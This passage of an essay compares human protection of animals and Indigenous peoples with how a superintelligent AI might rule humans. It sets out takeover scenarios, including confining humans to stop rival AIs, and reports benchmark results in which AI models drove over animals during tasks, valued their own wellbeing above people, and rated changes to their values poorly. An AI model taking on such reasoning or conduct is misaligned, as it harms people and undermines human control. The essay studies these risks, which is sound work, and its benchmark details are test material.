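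The inquiry concluded that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were taken by force between about 1910 and 1970, according to the NSW Department of Education's *The Stolen Generations*. The range is wide because many records were lost or never existed. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Grounds for Reparation* lists the main wrongs the inquiry found. Governments abused their powers when removing children, locked them up in institutions and abolished their parents' rights. The protectors and boards then broke their duties as guardians. The inquiry also concluded that the policy amounted to genocide because it aimed to make Indigenous people disappear as a distinct group, a conclusion some historians and commentators have disputed.

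Officials often said that removal would give the children a better life. The inquiry cited a 1994 survey in which people taken as children were no better educated or more likely to have a job than those who had grown up in their communities. They were also about twice as likely to have been arrested more than once in the previous five years. The comparison is imperfect, because officials may have chosen families already in difficulty, but it does not support the claim that the children benefited from removal.

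### Brazil's isolated peoples

Brazil has tried the opposite approach, protecting some peoples by leaving them alone. Until the 1980s, its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, sent teams into the forest to contact isolated groups, usually by leaving them pots and machetes. Contact brought influenza and measles. The Panará met government agents in 1973, when a highway was being built through their land. Two years later, 79 of several hundred Panará remained.

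In 1987 field agents at FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, persuaded it to stop initiating contact with isolated groups. Since then the rule has been to find out where a group lives, close the area to outsiders and stay away, unless the group seeks contact or is about to be wiped out. FUNAI has about 114 reports of isolated groups and has confirmed 28.

Evidence on how these peoples fare is thin because the policy rules out counting them directly. Agents estimate numbers from abandoned shelters, footprints and aerial photographs. The most encouraging case is the Massaco territory near the Bolivian border. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the isolated people there had at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250. Agents leave metal tools at the edge of the territory so that the inhabitants won't look for them on farms, and an automatic camera photographed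 a group of men collecting some. The inhabitants share no language with the agents, but they signal that they don't want visitors by planting sharpened stakes in the paths.

The "Man of the Hole", as outsiders called him, was the last of his people. Settlers and ranchers had probably killed the others by the mid-1990s. FUNAI tried to contact him until he shot an agent with an arrow in 2005, and from then on it guarded about 80 square kilometres of forest for him. It respected his wishes as far as it could, but with the rest of his people gone, it could save only his freedom. He died in his hammock in 2022, and nobody knows what he called himself or what language he spoke.

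Some researchers think the no-contact policy is a mistake. The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run and that most of them hide out of fear. They recommended well-planned contact with doctors on hand. A 2014 study of 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil, by Marcus Hamilton and colleagues, gives them some support. Every society had lost many people around the time of contact, but most were growing again within ten years. However, the study covered only societies that had survived, so it couldn't show how many had not. Indigenous organizations replied to Walker and Hill that nobody had the right to decide for people who had plainly refused contact.

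The policy also depends on who governs Brazil. In 2020 the government put a former missionary in charge of FUNAI's work with isolated peoples. In 2021 FUNAI extended the order protecting the land of the Piripkura by only six months. Agents knew of two Piripkura men still living in isolation. Survival International estimated in 2025 that half of the world's 196 uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years if governments and companies don't change course. It campaigns for these peoples and so has a reason to stress the danger, but loggers and miners do threaten them.

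Isolated peoples are therefore dominated in Pettit's sense, because they live as they like only while a government keeps renewing an order they have never heard of. But they have kept almost everything that the Aboriginal boards took away, including their children, their work and their choice of where to live. Pettit's theory classes both isolated peoples and those under the boards as unfree, though almost anyone would prefer one of these lives to the other.

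### How an AI protector would differ

All of these states were governing other humans. Aboriginal Australians were as capable as the officials who controlled them, which is largely why the wardship ended. The wards learned the law, organized, found allies and embarrassed governments. The 1997 inquiry was possible because some of those allies had power and the survivors could speak to the whole country. Humans could explain themselves to a superintelligence just as well, but would have much less chance of outmanoeuvring it.

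The boards' intentions were also often bad. Settlers wanted the land and cheap labour, and many officials hoped that Aboriginal people would vanish. A. O. Neville, Western Australia's chief protector for 25 years, controlled marriages partly for that purpose. He told a conference in 1937 that Australia might "eventually forget that there ever were any Aborigines". An AI that truly cared about humans would not behave like Neville, so the boards are poor evidence of what it would do.

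Australia's Aboriginal protection boards are evidence of how little the word "protection" guarantees. The boards had power over homes, wages, marriages and children, and a kind guardian would want the same powers. For many years most white Australians believed that the boards were using them kindly. The Aboriginal people under the boards' control knew otherwise, but the law gave more weight to the boards' opinion of what was good for them.

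### What people say they want

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, put a survey on its website to go with his book. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported how the first 14,866 respondents answered questions about whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of his twelve futures they preferred. But anyone could take part, and most respondents presumably came because they were interested in AI or the book, so the answers are no guide to public opinion.

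The descriptions of the futures would be a problem even with a proper sample. The survey page offered Conn's summary as a cheat sheet, which sometimes includes whether the people in a future like living there. Anyone choosing between the "benevolent dictator" and the zookeeper therefore learns in advance how they would feel about each, which is what Wozniak and Sparrow disagree about.

A poll from November 2026 is much more useful. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to be representative of American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

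| Opinion | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% |

Other surveys had similar results. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, but that Americans still preferred humans to make important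 decisions. So unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for their reluctance.

But polls on this subject are easy to bias. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours new technology, criticized an earlier Blue Rose survey for leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The same survey found 44% of Americans optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. It also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a claim ITIF said had no credible basis.

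The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*, a November 2025 survey of likely voters under 40 for the Heartland Institute. It found that 41% would support giving an advanced AI authority to control most public policy decisions, including 46% of men and 37% of women. A majority (56%) opposed letting an AI control the world's largest militaries, though 40% of those aged 18 to 24 supported it.

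The wording may have raised support. In the questionnaire that Rasmussen Reports (2025) published, a question about letting an AI determine people's rights began with the statement that many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The one about armies began with the war in Ukraine. Both questions presented an AI as the remedy for a human failure. But wording alone probably doesn't explain a figure as high as 41%, and young voters may think less of their present government than older voters do.

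None of these surveys asked what people would choose if an AI had already taken control. Someone who rejects a world run by superintelligence may still prefer living as its pet to dying, and would then care a great deal about how it treated them.

### The dispute of November 2026

That preference seems to be common among the people who build AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that machines will take over running society the "silent consensus". In *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), The Harvard Crimson reports that he told an audience at Harvard that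 it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, and urged them to reject it.

The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once an AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases. They compare handing over authority to using self-driving cars, which they think people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer.

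Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors".

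Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He said that people should not give up self-determination even if one ruler could decide faster than a parliament. He distinguished between letting an AI govern and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was still reasonable to infer that Amodei supported a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

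Amodei's distinction fits Pettit's theory quite well. A self-driving car doesn't dominate its passengers if they can get out and a regulator can take it off the road. But people could hand over many tasks, each for sensible reasons, and end up unable to take any of them back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand, even if they keep the legal right to overrule it.

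Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Amodei has a point, since all of these companies are building systems that do more and more without people. Five days later, however, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went somewhat further than a slogan when they wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

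Such a limit would restrict an AI's capacity to interfere, which is Pettit's first condition, while training an AI to be kind or to consult people would not. But the limit would be very hard to keep. Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they don't want to fall behind companies and countries that accept no limit. Nobody can yet measure how capable an AI can become before people are no longer able to take back control.

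## Where the comparison between animals and humans breaks down

OpenAI's leaders can at least propose a limit on how capable an AI becomes relative to people, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how capable humans became. Humans facing a superintelligence would differ from protected animals in several other ways, some of which make the human position worse.

### People train their possible protector

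Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the argument that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, and that humans should be just as careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. He found it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for example, but have never controlled what happens to mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did not deliberately steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI, though Carlsmith added that this control may not be good enough. In another essay, he still called the comparison the most succinct argument for AI risk.

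People can try to build an AI that likes them, whereas pandas cannot shape how humans feel about them. This difference favours humans, and it could outweigh all the others because it affects what the protector wants.

How much this helps depends on how precisely training can set a model's preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like, and nearly all favoured questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. They also avoided work from the real estate industry. Wang and colleagues found no obvious source in training for several of these preferences, which were stronger and more consistent in more capable models. An aversion to real estate is harmless, but it shows that training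 can give models preferences their developers didn't intend.

Even preferences that developers train for can fade. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that learned compassion for animals partway through training and then received different kinds of further training. A model then trained on general helpfulness scored 46.4% on moral reasoning in English, compared with 71.9% for one trained on computer programming. The researchers think the same could happen to any narrow value that later training doesn't reinforce. Concern for humans is presumably much less narrow than concern for animals, since developers reward it throughout training.

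### Speech and bargaining

Mason's group needed about twenty years to work out that polar bears may pace because they can't move on to new places. Humans could tell their protector what was wrong, object, make agreements and keep a record of what the protector had promised. These abilities would be a very large advantage if the protector already wanted humans to live well.

Being able to communicate is a smaller advantage if the protector doesn't care. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, borrows an example about ants from the researcher Katja Grace. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as working in dangerously small spaces, and people might pay them, but neither side can explain to the other what it wants. Humans and an AI could, but a trade also requires that humans have something to sell that the AI can't get more cheaply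 without them.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even trapped humans would have some bargaining power, because they could threaten to produce only what they need to live. Suppose people can produce 100 units of goods and need 40 to survive. If the AI takes everything above 40, they have no reason to produce more than that, and the AI gets nothing. If it takes only 30, they may go on producing 100 and keep 70, so both sides gain.

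The threat of a strike works only while the AI needs what humans make. If it could use the same land and energy to produce 1,000 units with its own machines, it would lose nothing in a strike and would give up a lot by leaving the land to humans. Bargaining therefore helps humans most in the early years, when an AI might still depend on human workers. Humans would be wise to get something lasting in return then, but the families at Coranderrk also won an agreement, and the government later changed the rules.

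Language also exposes humans to a risk that animals don't face. An AI might persuade people to accept an arrangement they would have refused if they had understood it.

### The danger humans could pose

An AI protecting humans would have a reason to confine them that no zoo has for confining pandas, because humans might build a rival AI. This is a strong reason to expect humans to lose their freedom but a weaker reason to expect them to die out, since confinement would remove most of the danger they pose to the AI.

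Humans have not been very patient with much smaller threats. Wolves lost their strict protection in the European Union although they kill only about one farm animal a year for every thousand sheep and goats there. If people built a rival superintelligence, the first one could lose everything. An AI so far ahead that no rival could catch up would have less reason to confine people, but it might have no reason to release them.

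People could try to bargain by threatening to build a rival, but that threat would give their protectors a strong reason to confine them before they started.

### One protector or many

Governments, landowners, charities and courts all shape how humans protect animals, and they often have conflicting aims. These conflicts have harmed animals when one ministry subsidized the farms that another was trying to keep out of a reserve. But the division of power has also helped animals, because campaigners could take a government to court. If a single AI protected humans, they would avoid the harm from conflicting policies but would have no separate court in which to challenge the AI.

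With several AIs, much would depend on whether it is easier to attack humans or to defend them. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to leave humans alone. If any one of them can ruin the Earth by itself, humans are safe only if all five want to spare them:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

If any one of them can protect humans against the other four, humans are in danger only if all five are hostile:

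1 − 0.2^5 ≈ 99.97%

A single AI would give humans 80%. So the number of AIs could make humans much safer or much less safe, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes that the AIs' values are independent, which seems doubtful. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because companies train them on much of the same text. If all five AIs would make the same choice, the chance is 80% in both cases, and five protectors are no better or worse than one.

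### Horses and substitutes

Horses were in a much better position than most animals because people needed them. After people invented cars, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. A fall of the same proportion would reduce 8 billion people to fewer than 1.6 billion.

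Many of the remaining horses exist because people like them. Yudkowsky and Soares think even fewer would be left if people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Cars replaced only what made horses useful, but an AI might also be able to replace whatever it liked about humans.

This difference counts heavily against humans, but we can't tell how heavily from the conservation record, because conservationists have never had to stop people from replacing pandas with a similar animal they liked better. People who keep a wild species because they like it have had to keep the species itself, or at least pictures of it. The danger would be much smaller if the AI cared about particular people, just as someone who loves an old horse doesn't usually trade it in for a nicer one.

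### Whether neglect would be harmless

The essay that discusses Grace's ants draws a much more hopeful conclusion from animals. It argues that when agents have different goals and at least one is powerful, they usually help, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. Swimmers avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. The essay concludes that because such relationships are far more common than extermination, an AI would most likely treat humans in one of these ways, even if its goals were quite different from ours.

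According to the essay, greater ability wouldn't change these odds, because it would make it easier not only to kill humans but also to avoid them or cooperate with them.

The essay is right that deliberate extermination is rare, but it concedes that human indifference has left many rainforest plants and animals much worse off. This concession is significant because the steep fall in wildlife populations since 1970 happened mostly without anybody wishing the animals harm. People destroyed the animals' habitats to get farmland, timber and electricity.

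The same evidence counts against the claim that ability makes no difference to the odds. Humans have become far more capable since 1970, and if the claim were true, wildlife should have done about as well in recent decades as it did before. But people used much of their new ability to clear and build more, and someone clearing a forest for soybeans doesn't compare the cost of killing the frogs with the cost of avoiding them.

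Averaging across all species' relationships with humans is also misleading. Most of the species that humans ignore without much harm are tiny, or live in places such as the open ocean where few people want to build. Others, such as rats and pigeons, live on what people throw away. Humans are large, breed slowly and need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. They also live on the planet where an AI would start building. An indifferent AI would therefore affect humans more as humans affect orangutans than as they affect jellyfish.

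The essay also uses a high threshold for catastrophe. It notes that people kill huge numbers of mosquitoes without coming close to a catastrophe for mosquitoes as a class. By that standard, an AI could kill several billion people without it counting as a catastrophe for humanity.

### How current AI models treat animals

Researchers can already measure how AI models treat beings weaker than people. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes using the unequal relationship between humans and animals as an analogy for judging the risks of superintelligence. Several groups have since put AI models in charge of something that could hurt an animal.

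*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play a farming game in which two tractors bring in corn. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel, about 1% of a full tank. No tractor ever ran out of fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

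In one version, the instructions said that the crew would be scored on its crops, its teamwork and its morality, without defining morality. The other version left morality out. These are the shares of encounters in which some of the models drove over the animal:

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
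| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A model could spare the animals and still harvest well. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and brought in more of its own corn than any other model. But whether it spared them depended entirely on one item in its instructions. Even when the instructions mentioned morality, adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18%. Some models drove over animals when going around them had no downside, which counts against the idea that a tiny amount of concern is enough when protection requires little sacrifice.

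Claude Sonnet 5 also killed more of the animals it met when a detour used more fuel, from 17% at 1 unit to 38.7% at 8 units. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. If species made no difference, the chance of all nine leaning the same way would be only about 1 in 256. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. Humans under a superintelligence would not be anyone else's property, so in this respect they would be more like the boars.

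The version of the instructions that doesn't mention morality may make the models look more callous than they are. The tractor wasn't real, and the instructions described flattening things as free, which a model could easily take as permission. But a superintelligence that had taken over would have nobody above it to add a line about morality, so its concern for humans would have to come from its training.

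Another benchmark shows the same dependence on instructions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book trips for customers who never mentioned animals. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time and the worst about 19%. These low scores were partly by design, since the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. When the instructions described a travel company that cares about animals, avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

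The AI travel agents were more likely to avoid cruel activities when people had publicized the cruelty. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, the correlation between avoidance and public attention to welfare was 0.58, which is suggestive but rests on few cases. If models learn concern from human complaints, that is good news for humans, because they have written far more about their own suffering than about any other animal's.

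### Choices between lives

Other studies ask models directly what they value. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognized 86% of the remarks as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but judged only 34% morally wrong. More capable models were not consistently more critical.

The same researchers gave seven models a choice between two sinking boats. The models nearly always saved one human over several dogs or pigs, even as many as 100, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults had. But when a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine and had equal mental abilities, every model had no preference. When the chimpanzee was more mentally capable, five of the seven models preferred to save it, while human respondents still chose the human.

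Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models care more about mental ability than about species. The models may have done so only because the question drew attention to ability. But if a superintelligence followed such a rule, humans would lose the advantage they have over dogs and pigs, because the AI and any new minds it built would be more capable than humans.

Mazeika and colleagues went further and calculated exchange rates between lives. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in world poverty, and fitted a score to each event that best explained the choices. For the exchange rates, they compared different numbers of lives and fitted the curve

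U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where U is the score, N is the number of lives, a is how much the number matters and b is the score of a single life. They found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged the finding about nationality. GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison between countries when it had that option, but a ranking of countries reappeared when the researchers removed it.

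The formula shows how a slight lean could produce a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is

e^(difference in b / a)

Suppose the difference in b is 0.23. The rate is about 1.26 to 1 if a is 1, but 10 to 1 if a is 0.1 because the model gives little weight to the number of lives. A model that is nearly indifferent but has to choose could therefore look extremely biased. Mazeika and colleagues might answer that people who deny a prejudice can still act on it. They also found that the models' preferences stayed much the same when they changed the language or wording. Neither study shows what GPT-4o would do if real lives were at stake.

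### From today's models to a superintelligence

A model's statements about animals are a poor guide even to its own behavior. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the match between models' stated values and their choices depended heavily on the method. The match improved when models could abstain from stating their values, but fell to about zero or below when they could also abstain from the choices.

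The animal studies contain similar contradictions. Models in the speciesism study were far more willing to write about killing pigs and cows than about killing cats, dogs and dolphins, but models driving tractors in the farming game killed more wild animals than farm animals. This may be because opossums attract less sympathy than dolphins. Of the four models in both the farming game and an earlier comparison of travel agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the kindest to animals as a travel agent but killed the most as a driver. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that four AI systems would all sacrifice one cat to save five lobsters, but let the lobsters die once the researchers mentioned that the cat was called Henry.

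Reasoning well about animals isn't enough to protect them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a benchmark that grades answers on 13 qualities, such as whether they consider future effects on animals. A model could do well on all 13 and still harm an animal when it acts, for example by driving over a pig.

Tests can also reveal what the tester wants. When Brazilek and colleagues told two of the tractor drivers that they would be scored on how they treated animals, both killed fewer than 1% of them. A much stronger system would presumably be better at guessing what was being scored without being told, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of kindness.

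Power would also change the situation. A superintelligence could gain a planet by neglecting humans, who might build a rival to it, whereas these models faced no such incentive or threat when dealing with an opossum. A superintelligence would also have gone through much more training, which could strengthen or erase any concern today's models have. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their values had changed, although the models didn't resist such changes. If that pattern continues, an AI may keep the values it has when it takes power.

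### Poverty, disorder and unequal power

A superintelligence could be rich and well organized, which no conservation agency has ever been. It would still be far more powerful than the population it protected. The failures in the conservation record can therefore be sorted by their main cause:

| Finding about animals or people under protection | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Many threatened species get no money | Poverty |
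| Reserves lack rangers | Poverty |
| Species wait years for legal protection | Disorder |
| Governments subsidize the destruction of nature | Disorder |
| Reserves go where nobody wants the land | Unequal power |
| Officials exempt an oil field from the law | Unequal power |
| Zoos decide which animals may breed | Unequal power |
| A government rewrites the rules after its wards win | Unequal power |

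The failures of species protection caused by poverty and disorder are weak evidence about how a single superintelligence would protect humans. But disorder could return if there were several AIs, and an AI in a hurry might act as if it were short of resources.

Wealth makes the failures caused by unequal power less likely in some cases, since an AI with plenty of land elsewhere has less reason to take a human town. But wealth doesn't give the people in the town any way to refuse. Better organization could even leave them less protected, because the snail darter and the spotted owl owed their protection partly to one branch of government blocking another.

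Some cases involve both a shortage of resources and the animals' lack of say. Nuremberg's zoo shot twelve baboons because it had run out of room, and a richer zoo could have built another enclosure. But the zoo decided how many baboons to breed, how much room they deserved and which of them would die. With unlimited money it might have made kinder decisions, but the baboons would still have had no part in them.

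People favor turtles over lizards as a matter of taste, not because of poverty, disorder or unequal power. A bigger budget would help the lizards only if somebody wanted to spend it on them. Taste is the only thing in this record that humans may be able to influence in their own protector, and they would have to do so before the protector is in charge.
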